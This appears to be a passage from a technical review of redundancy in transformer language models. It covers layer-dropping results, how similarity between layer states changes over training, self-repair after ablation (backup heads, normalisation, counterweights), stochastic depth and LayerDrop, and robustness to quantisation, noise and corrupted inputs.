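*Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence that redundancy is present before training. It reports high redundancy in attention sublayers both in randomly initialised models and throughout training. An earlier version, *What Matters in Transformers?* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2024), scores whole layers and sublayers by Block Influence, then deletes the lowest-scoring ones all at once, without retraining. The table gives average accuracy over eight tests, on which guessing would score about 37.5%.

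| Model and number deleted | Intact | Whole layers | MLP sublayers | Attention sublayers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B, 8 of 40 | 68.2% | 60.7% | 61.9% | 68.1% |
| Mistral-7B, 8 of 32 | 70.3% | 58.6% | 53.4% | 69.8% |
| Llama-2-70B, 32 of 80 | 73.9% | 49.3% | 55.7% | 73.8% |

Smaller models lose more accuracy when attention sublayers are deleted. Deleting half of them lowered Llama-3-70B's average on four tests from 75.1% to 73.3% and made it 43% faster, but deleting the same share lowered Llama-3-8B's average by 12 points. All of these tests have a fixed set of answers, so the losses could be larger when a model has to write out a solution.

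He et al. attribute the redundancy to sparse attention, over-smoothed token states and small attention outputs, all of which limit what attention adds to the residual stream. Simple calculations suggest that these causes matter at different stages of training.

Trained language models often give a large share of attention to the first token of a text, even when that token means little, and this pattern emerges during training. *When Attention Collapses* (2024) found a related pattern in trained GPT-2 models with 24 to 48 layers, where the attention matrices of many deeper layers were close to rank 1. An attention matrix has one row of weights per token, and each row adds up to 1, so in a matrix of exactly rank 1 all rows are identical. The first token can attend only to itself, so every other token would also attend only to the first token, and all tokens would receive the same vector regardless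 of the rest of the text.

This can't be the usual cause in an untrained model, because with small random weights the relevance scores are near zero and attention spreads almost evenly over the text. Spreading attention evenly also makes the output small, but because averaging n unrelated vectors of length 1 gives a vector of length about 1/√n. Over 100 tokens, that length is about 0.1. If the stream has length 2 and the output is at right angles to it, the attention sublayer scores 0.001. Under the same conditions, an MLP output of length 1, which isn't averaged over tokens, scores 0.106.

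Over-smoothing means that the states of different tokens become alike. Suppose two tokens have the states (1, 0) and (0, 1), and attention adds their average, (0.5, 0.5), to both. Their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.6, and a second round raises it to 0.88. Once all tokens hold nearly the same vector, every mixture of them is nearly the same too, so attention can't pass on information specific to any token. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) measured over-smoothing in an untrained BERT model and found that sufficiently strong skip connections around attention kept the tokens distinct. 60-layer models whose tokens were already alike before training failed to train, so any working model must have begun with its tokens at least partly distinct.

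Over-smoothing also weakens the averaging effect, because averaging identical vectors does not shorten them. Attention may therefore contribute little before training because it averages over many unrelated tokens, and little after training because it concentrates on one token. If so, the low scores in untrained and trained models have partly different causes, although He and colleagues are right that both have them.

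The earlier version also followed MAP-Neo-7B, an open model, through checkpoints 500 billion tokens apart. The scores of attention sublayers stayed low and changed slowly, while those of MLP sublayers and whole layers gradually rose. He and colleagues conclude that the redundancy of attention is inherent. Whole layers became less redundant by the same measure as training went on, so that conclusion doesn't extend to them.

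Even if low attention scores result from the architecture, training may determine which parts of attention matter. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019) found evidence that the relative importance of each attention head in translation models was set early in training.

### Similar states before and after training

D_eff, which scores how alike a model's states are across all depths, gives less uniform results. The further the score falls below the reference for equal, unrelated updates, the more similar the states are. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* compares trained models with untrained ones of the same design. The figures below are its scores converted to gaps below that reference, each uncertain by about a point because of rounding.

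| Model | Gap with random weights | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-13B | 40% | 40% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 37% | 40% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26% | 41% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 24% |

For each untrained design in the table, the researchers averaged the scores from five sets of random weights. Each design's five scores were almost identical, so neither the differences between designs nor the large changes in the Qwen and Llama models are due to chance.

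The paper concludes that architecture and initialisation largely determine the scale of D_eff and that training changes it modestly. Its evidence is that D_eff divided by the number of layers never differed by more than 0.018 between a trained model and its untrained counterpart. But in a 24-layer model, this ratio is only 0.042 when all states are identical and 0.080 when the updates are unrelated, so a difference of 0.018 is nearly half of that range. In some families, training changes the similarity of states a good deal, in either direction.

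Untrained layers probably produce such similar states because a wide random matrix roughly preserves the angles between its inputs. Two untrained layers that read nearly the same stream therefore write in unrelated directions but arrange the texts in much the same way, and CKA, on which D_eff is based, compares only the arrangement. Updates also accumulate along the skip connections, which adds to the similarity. Slightly weakening the skip connections of a 12-layer model did not change D_eff relative to depth, and weakening them enough to raise this ratio substantially also made training fail.

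Checkpoints show when the gap reaches its trained level. In OLMo-2-1B, it was already about 40% at the earliest checkpoint after initialisation, at 21 billion tokens. It was 40–41% in the 7B model from 412 billion to 3.5 trillion tokens, and 40–43% in the 13B model from initialisation to 5 trillion. But in Pythia-1.4B, it fell steadily from about 44% at 2 billion tokens to 26% at 300 billion. The researchers don't attribute this difference to any single design choice, since the two model families differ in many ways. Ten of the 35 planned checkpoints were unavailable or failed to load.

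The OLMo-2 results fit the prediction for built-in redundancy, but an unchanged gap doesn't mean the updates stayed the same. Random updates can resemble one another because they come from similar inputs, while learned updates can do so because they make similar corrections. D_eff would not distinguish between these causes.

### Layers become harder to replace

Garcia tested replacement and interchange on all 23 pairs of neighbouring layers in each of two 24-layer Pythia models, using five checkpoints from random weights to the final training step. For each pair, he subtracted the KL divergence for interchange from that for replacement. A large difference means that neighbouring layers are much easier to reorder than to replace. The average difference grew from 0.035 to 0.263 in Pythia-410M and from 0.034 to 0.403 in Pythia-1.4B, though it did not increase at every checkpoint.

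Part of this growth would happen even if the relationship between the layers never changed. An untrained model has no sharp predictions to disturb, so both divergences start small. If training multiplied each by ten, their difference would also grow tenfold. The ratio of interchange to replacement damage avoids this problem, but Garcia does not report how the ratio changes across checkpoints.

He does report ratios for small models that he trained from scratch. In a 16-layer model with 152 million parameters, interchanging neighbouring layers did about a third to a half as much damage as replacement (median ratios of 0.35 and 0.56, depending on how the model encoded word order). For layers three apart, the ratios were 1.16 and 1.24, so interchange did slightly more damage than replacement, contrary to Garcia's general claim that it never does. Neighbouring layers thus ended up nearly independent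 of order but hard to duplicate, as one would expect if each had learned a different function.

The differences between neighbouring layers grew unevenly. At the end of training, the average difference was larger in Pythia-1.4B than in the 410M model, but the median was smaller (0.067 against 0.148). Most pairs in the larger model had small differences, and a few, above all the pair at the edge of the network, had very large ones.

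Both studies measured Pythia-1.4B, so their results can be compared. Pythia's 143,000 training steps cover 300 billion tokens, so the D_eff measurement at 2 billion tokens falls at about step 1,000. From that step to the end of training, the model's states became less alike. Over the same period, the average replacement-minus-interchange difference for pairs up to three layers apart rose from −0.005 to 0.347, and increased for 92% of the pairs. Both measures suggest that training made this model's layers more distinct.

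### Specialisation in a small multitask network

Training can also divide the work inside a network. *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks* (Shi, Ouyang and Qian, 2026) describes a plain network with three hidden layers of 300 units, trained on five tasks at once. The input was a pair of seven-bit sequences, a and b, and separate parts of the output had to give a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b).

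They added a Lasso penalty to the loss. This penalty is proportional to the absolute size of the weights and pushes many of them to zero. They then estimated how much removing each weight would change each task's output. Their modularity score is high when each important weight matters to only one task. It builds on the inverse participation ratio, which is calculated by squaring each task's share of a weight's importance and adding the squares. The ratio is 1 if the weight matters to only one task and 0.2 if it matters equally to all five.

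Shi and colleagues calculated the score at five checkpoints, from 1,000 to 5,000 passes through the training data, in 30 networks for each penalty strength. Without a penalty, the three layers ended with median scores of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.28, so the deepest was no more modular than the first. With a penalty strength of 5, the deepest layer's score rose from 0.52 at the first checkpoint to 0.88 at the last, while the middle layer levelled off at an intermediate value and the first stayed fairly unspecialised. Doubling the strength made the deepest layer modular sooner, with a score of 0.73 at the first checkpoint, but its final score was about the same (0.87).

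The groups of weights the researchers identified also worked on their own, which is better evidence of specialisation than the score alone. When they kept only the weights that mattered most to one task and set the rest to zero, the network still performed that task well and did worse on the others. They also fed the output of the addition group into the multiplication group to calculate a(a + b) without retraining.

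The experiment provides only limited evidence about large language models. Its tasks had separate outputs, which favours separation in the deepest layer, whereas a language model uses one vocabulary for everything. The effect also depended on the penalty, and the deeper layers were less modular when the penalty was on squared weights, as it is in the weight decay common in language models. Shi and colleagues also found task-selective groups in a two-layer transformer, but they traced the change over training only in the plain network.

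In the penalised networks, the deepest layer contained separate parts for five tasks, so deleting the whole layer would harm all five. A layer can therefore become more modular without specialising in one task. The experiment shows that training can create separate parts for different tasks within a layer even when the design does not prescribe them, but it does not show that a particular layer of a large model will come to serve one task.

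### What the design provides and training changes

Much of the similarity between states comes from the architecture, because networks with skip connections and random weights already show it. Training raises, lowers or preserves that similarity, depending on the model family. Attention updates are also weak before training, although the sparse attention that helps keep them weak later is probably learned.

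A layer is removable only relative to a task the network can perform. An untrained network can't perform any, so useful removability arises during training, although a design that keeps updates small makes it more likely. Exchangeability seems to decrease during training, because random layers have no particular functions and training gives them functions that a copy of another layer can't perform. Shared information is at least partly learned. In the digit classifiers of Gutknecht and colleagues, redundancy between neurons rose sharply during the first pass through the data, and the synergistic core was absent from an untrained language model.

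Design and training also interact. In DepthBench, models were trained on the same data and differed only in residual design, yet their late layers ended up depending on each other to very different degrees. A property can therefore be missing at initialisation and still depend on the architecture.

No study has yet followed one training run with several of these measures at once. Researchers could save checkpoints from initialisation onwards, most often in the first few billion tokens, and test each one on the same texts. They would record D_eff, the score of every sublayer, the ratio of interchange damage to replacement damage and, once the model predicts better than chance, the effect of each deletion. Repeating the run with new initial weights would show whether the same layers end up removable. If they do, a layer's position in the architecture determines whether it can be removed. If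 the number of removable layers stays the same but their positions change, the architecture sets only the amount of redundancy, and training determines where it lies.

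## Does redundancy make a network more robust?

A network can be robust to lost layers, to inaccurate weights or activations, or to altered inputs, and redundancy may help with one but not another. Suppose two layers respond to the same word in a prompt, each adds 1 to the score of answer B, and the model gives this answer if the total is above 0.5. Deleting one layer leaves a score of 1, so the model still answers B. If each layer's output contains independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the model errs 14% of the time, compared with 31% if it had only one of the layers. If the same noise affects both layers at once, it errs 23% of the time. If a typo makes the word unrecognisable, neither layer adds anything to the score, so the second layer does not help.

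### Direct and total effects

Deleting a component changes the input to everything after it. A component's direct effect on a logit is what its output adds through the skip connections, with all other components held fixed. Its total effect is the change in the logit when researchers ablate the component (remove or replace its output) and let the rest of the network respond. Self-repair is the difference between the two effects.

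In the following invented example, an attention head contributes 2 logits to the right answer, but removing it costs only 0.5.

| Source | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed head | 2.0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| Later head that favours the same answer | 0.2 | 0.9 | +0.7 |
| Later MLP that suppresses the answer | −0.6 | −0.1 | +0.5 |
| All other components | 3.4 | 3.4 | 0 |
| Rescaling by the final normalisation | – | 0.3 | +0.3 |
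| Logit of the answer | 5.0 | 4.5 | −0.5 |

The later components and the normalisation restore 1.5 of the 2 logits, or 75%.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured the direct and total effects of sublayers in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer language model, on 1,209 factual prompts. They ablated one sublayer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though losing a sublayer can also disrupt later ones. For example, ablating the attention sublayer in layer 18 made the attention sublayer in layer 20 contribute more to the predicted token. They named this response the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Late MLPs, which normally lowered the logit of the most likely token, also lowered it less after ablation.

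Self-repair was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logits. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, because they influence the output through later layers. The last few layers have little after them that could compensate, so self-repair can't protect all depths equally.

### What normalisation contributes

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads instead of whole sublayers and used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely between tokens, from restoring almost nothing to raising the right answer's logit above its level before the ablation.

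Some of the repair happened even when no later component changed its output. The final normalisation divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. If removing a head shortens the stream, everything that remains counts for slightly more. Where S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it, a head with nothing but the normalisation after it changes the logit by

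(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect.

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 12, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.24 − 0.51 = −0.27, so the 2% change in scale offsets almost half of the loss.

Ablating a head tends to shrink the stream because the head's output often points partly in the same direction as the rest of the stream. Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. The LayerNorm divisor fell on 91% of those tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output from other text, and on all of them when they set the output to zero.

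Normalisation compensated for around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. Rushing and Nanda treat this as a rough indication, because the ratio takes extreme values on some tokens and they had to limit it to between 0 and 100%. Their discussion also gives 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. For example, if self-repair restored 60% of a direct effect and normalisation restored 30%, normalisation would account for half of the self-repair.

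### Backup heads and counterweights

Later experiments held the normalisation fixed to see what effect remained. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2 small on sentences such as "Anna and Tom cooked dinner, then Tom passed the salt to", which should end with "Anna". Earlier work had identified three main heads, which copy the right name to the output, and eight backup heads. Removing the three main heads lowered the right name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the backups' combined contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

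When Gong and colleagues removed the main heads but held the backups at their original outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.57. The backups' response therefore helped cause the repair. With the normalisation frozen, the backups kept about 80% of the growth in their importance, so rescaling can't be the main explanation in this case.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such components do not switch on when something breaks. Four models judged whether statements were true or false. In each, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers moved these neurons gradually from their normal activation (λ = 1) to the activation for a matching statement with the opposite truth value (λ = −1), and measured how much each of 81 later neurons and other small components supported the right verdict. Most of the results fitted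 a straight line:

contribution = a + γλ.

Of the 81 components, 68 had slopes that were reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three settings also predicted the results at two settings in between fairly well. A backup that activated only after a failure would have stayed flat and then risen. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative slope a counterweight, because it always pulls against the main signal. When the signal weakens, the counterweight pulls less, which looks like repair.

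The straight line is good evidence against a switch, but the term "counterweight" also covers components that help in the intact model. If a is 0.5 and γ is −0.3, the component contributes 0.2 normally and 0.8 when λ is −1. It helps more when the main neurons fail, so most people would call it a backup. The components also came from a list selected for output weights that favour or suppress words about truth, so the proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere.

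In the cases Ahmad and colleagues checked, normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response. This is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's 30%, because replacing an activation with its opposite need not shorten the stream, and Ahmad and colleagues say their check does not apply to deletions.

### Learned backup or side effect?

A backup that only matters when a component fails seems to waste parameters, since components don't normally fail when people use a model. An early suggestion was that dropout, which silences random units during training, forces networks to learn backups. But Chinchilla 7B was trained without any form of dropout and still developed backups, so dropout can't be necessary. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may sometimes break components, which would favour networks that can cope, but they did not test this.

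Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads can do the same task and that a later head does it only if it still needs doing. Self-repair would then follow from the kind of step-by-step refinement that Greff and colleagues proposed for image networks. Self-repair would not apply to every function, however, since Rushing and Nanda's impression was that induction heads are not repaired.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, found evidence of a more specific role for suppression. In smaller Pythia models, the right name's lead in the same kind of sentence rises above its final value at an intermediate layer, and later layers reduce it. During training, the strength of suppression broadly followed the size of this overshoot. The suppressing heads may therefore exist to correct excessive confidence, with repair as a by-product, but a correlation across checkpoints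 does not establish this explanation.

Where normalisation contributes to the repair, it clearly does so as a side effect. The rest of the repair comes from learned components, but none of these experiments shows that training favoured those components because they protect against damage.

### What this means for ablation

A small total effect does not show that a component does little in the intact network. It also does not show that the component's backup is unimportant, because the backup may have almost no effect until the main component is gone. In GPT-2 small, removing the three main heads and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Testing one part at a time would miss this extra damage, as it would with whole layers.

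To find out what a component contributes, researchers can report its direct and total effects side by side, freeze the normalisation, and replace its output with outputs from other text instead of zeros. For pruning, the total effect is the right measure, because skipping a layer sets its output to zero in the finished model, where the rescaling still happens and later layers still respond. This holds only if the tests remove together all the layers that will be pruned.

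### Training with missing layers

Networks can also practise without some of their layers. Stochastic depth, which Huang and colleagues introduced for residual image networks in 2016, skips random blocks at each training step:

h(l+1) = h(l) + b × f(h(l)),

where b is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. After training, every block runs, with its update multiplied by p so that its average size matches what later blocks saw in training. A common schedule lowers p steadily from nearly 1 at the first block to 0.5 at the last. In a network of 54 blocks, about 40 are then active in a typical step, which saves around a quarter of the computation.

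LayerDrop, which Fan, Grave and Joulin proposed for transformers in 2019, skips whole layers in the same way. Its main purpose is to let users remove layers, for example every second one, from a trained model without retraining it.

Randomly silencing parts of a residual network during training may not make it much more tolerant of damage than it already is. Veit and colleagues found that stochastic depth made their image network only slightly more resilient to deleted blocks. Random silencing seems to help more in networks without skip connections, judging by the drop in vulnerability that Gutknecht and colleagues measured in their digit classifiers.

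The protection also depends on how many layers are missing. If training drops each layer of a 32-layer model with 20% probability, the model runs without about six layers per step on average, and without half or more of them in only about one step in 7,000. Removing half the layers after training would therefore take it far outside the conditions it was trained under. A higher drop rate would prepare it better but make training noisier.

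Randomly skipping layers may also reduce specialisation. A computation that needs five particular layers is available in only 33% of steps at a skipping rate of 20%, and in 3% at a rate of 50%. This favours computations that fit into fewer layers or that several layers duplicate. The duplicates take up capacity that the full network could have used otherwise. Random skipping can still improve accuracy when a network would otherwise overfit a small dataset, but this benefit matters less for language models that see most of their training text only once.

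### Low-precision weights

Quantisation stores weights with fewer bits, which introduces small errors everywhere without removing any components. Gupta and colleagues tested whether self-repair also limits this kind of damage. They used a deliberately poor method to round the weights of ten heads in Pythia-410M to 4 bits, choosing the heads that contributed most to retrieving the right name. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the right name's lead fell by only 0.54.

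Larger models repaired less of the damage. When Gupta and colleagues removed heads that together contributed 0.5 logits, Pythia-410M made up for the entire loss, while Pythia-12B still lost 0.38. With a better method of 4-bit rounding, the share of the damage that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest model to 91% in the largest, though it did not rise with every increase in size. The small model's heads had more suppression to release, at 1.1 logits compared with 0.2 in the large model.

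Deletion tests suggest almost the reverse. When He and colleagues removed half of the attention sublayers from their models, the larger models lost less accuracy. But the studies damaged different parts of the network and measured different things. A large model could have many attention sublayers that matter little on multiple-choice tests and still repair damage to a few essential heads poorly.

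The larger models actively compensated for some of the damage. When Gupta and colleagues prevented the backup heads in Pythia-12B from responding to ablation, the damage grew from 0.58 to 0.88 logits. But the results cover one artificial task, with simulated quantisation that left the suppressing heads intact. Ordinary quantisation would also affect those heads, which could weaken the repair.

### Redundant but fragile

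Information can have many copies in a network and still be easy to drown out. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Output Dilution*, compared OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model, with OLMo-2 1B, an ordinary model with the same number of layers and the same width. He trained linear probes to tell sentences with moral content from neutral ones. OLMoE has 64 experts in each of its 16 layers, and probes on 1,020 of these 1,024 experts were more than 75% accurate. The information was therefore highly redundant across experts, but this is not evidence about redundancy across layers.

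Probes on the full states of both models peaked at 99% accuracy. Reblitz-Richardson then added random noise to the states and recorded the level at which accuracy fell below 60%. This noise level averaged 0.92 in OLMoE and 3.81 in OLMo-2, a ratio of about 4 (one figure caption gives 5.1). He attributes the difference to "output dilution". Each OLMoE layer sends a token through eight experts and averages their outputs, and the result was on average 74 times smaller than the MLP output in OLMo-2.

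Averaging can't explain that whole difference. The average of eight unrelated vectors of equal length is only about 2.8 times shorter than each of them. Most of the difference must come from smaller outputs of the individual experts or from other differences between the models, including their training data.

The noise also had the same absolute size in both models. Doubling every state in a Pre-LN network would barely change its predictions, because the next normalisation would remove the change, yet the network would tolerate twice as much noise on this test. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the test partly measures scale. Noise proportional to the length of each state would give a fairer comparison, particularly for quantisation, where larger numbers usually have larger rounding errors. The result does show that having many copies of some information need not make it robust to fixed-size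 noise, because all the copies pass through one sum and noise added after that point affects them together.

A small experiment on image networks suggests the opposite, but has a similar problem of scale. Sathish and Sheet (2019), in *Unit Impulse Response as an Explainer of Redundancy*, trained a standard digit classifier and a version with ten times as many parameters per layer. The larger network had more filters with similar responses. It also lost less accuracy when the researchers shuffled one channel of the first layer's output between images. However, the standard network has six such channels and the larger one about 60, so the test disturbed 17% of the first layer in the standard network and under 2% in the larger one. Shuffling the same share of channels in both would show whether the similar filters helped.

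### Altered inputs

Redundancy inside a network is easy to confuse with redundancy in its input. A reader can still infer the rule behind the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 when the 6 is hidden. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained small transformers without MLPs to continue such sequences, using only clean examples. The models often continued a sequence correctly even when many of its numbers were missing or wrong.

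Garg and Beck also disabled four, six or all eight attention heads in one layer of such a model while it worked on corrupted sequences. Accuracy, averaged over the layers they tried, stayed close to its usual level. No single layer's heads seem to be responsible for recovery, which fits the idea that several layers can perform it. However, one layer could matter a great deal without lowering the average much, and the experiment did not compare models with more and less redundancy.

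At the first layer of the 10-layer model, restoring the correct state at a corrupted number had about 20 times the effect of restoring it at an intact number. By the fourth or fifth layer, restoring it at the intact numbers had the larger effect. Pretrained language models showed a similar shift at varying depths. Errors in the input have therefore spread to other tokens by the time the later layers run. Many of the removable layers in large language models are among these later layers, and two that could replace each other would both start from the same affected states.

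After training on corrupted examples, the small model still answered half of the sequences correctly with 90% of positions corrupted, up from 40% without that training. Its accuracy on clean sequences did not measurably fall. The number of layers stayed the same, but Garg and Beck did not measure whether their redundancy changed.

### Testing a redundancy score directly

None of these experiments tests whether a layer's redundancy score, such as its Block Influence, predicts resistance to noise, quantisation or adversarial inputs (inputs altered on purpose to cause an error). The result could differ for each kind of damage. In the earlier example, a layer adds (0, 1) to the stream (10, 0), which gives it a Block Influence of only 0.005, and the model answers B if the second coordinate is above 0.5. A 10% error in the layer's output, which quantising its weights might cause, shifts the second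 coordinate by at most about 0.1 and leaves the answer unchanged. But random noise in the stream with a standard deviation of 1 would make the answer wrong 31% of the time. If the layer had added (0, 10), its Block Influence would be 0.29, and the same noise would almost never change the answer. So a layer with a low score could tolerate quantisation while the model is still sensitive to noise in the stream.

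Researchers could test this within one model by quantising a single layer at a time and comparing the damage with that layer's Block Influence and with the damage from deleting it. To compare whole networks, they could train several models of the same size at different LayerDrop rates, confirm that their redundancy differs, and select versions with equal accuracy on clean inputs. They could then test each model with layers deleted, with noise added in proportion to the length of its states, with 4-bit weights, and on adversarial inputs. If redundancy protects only against missing parts, the models trained at higher LayerDrop rates should do better when layers are deleted but no better on adversarial inputs.
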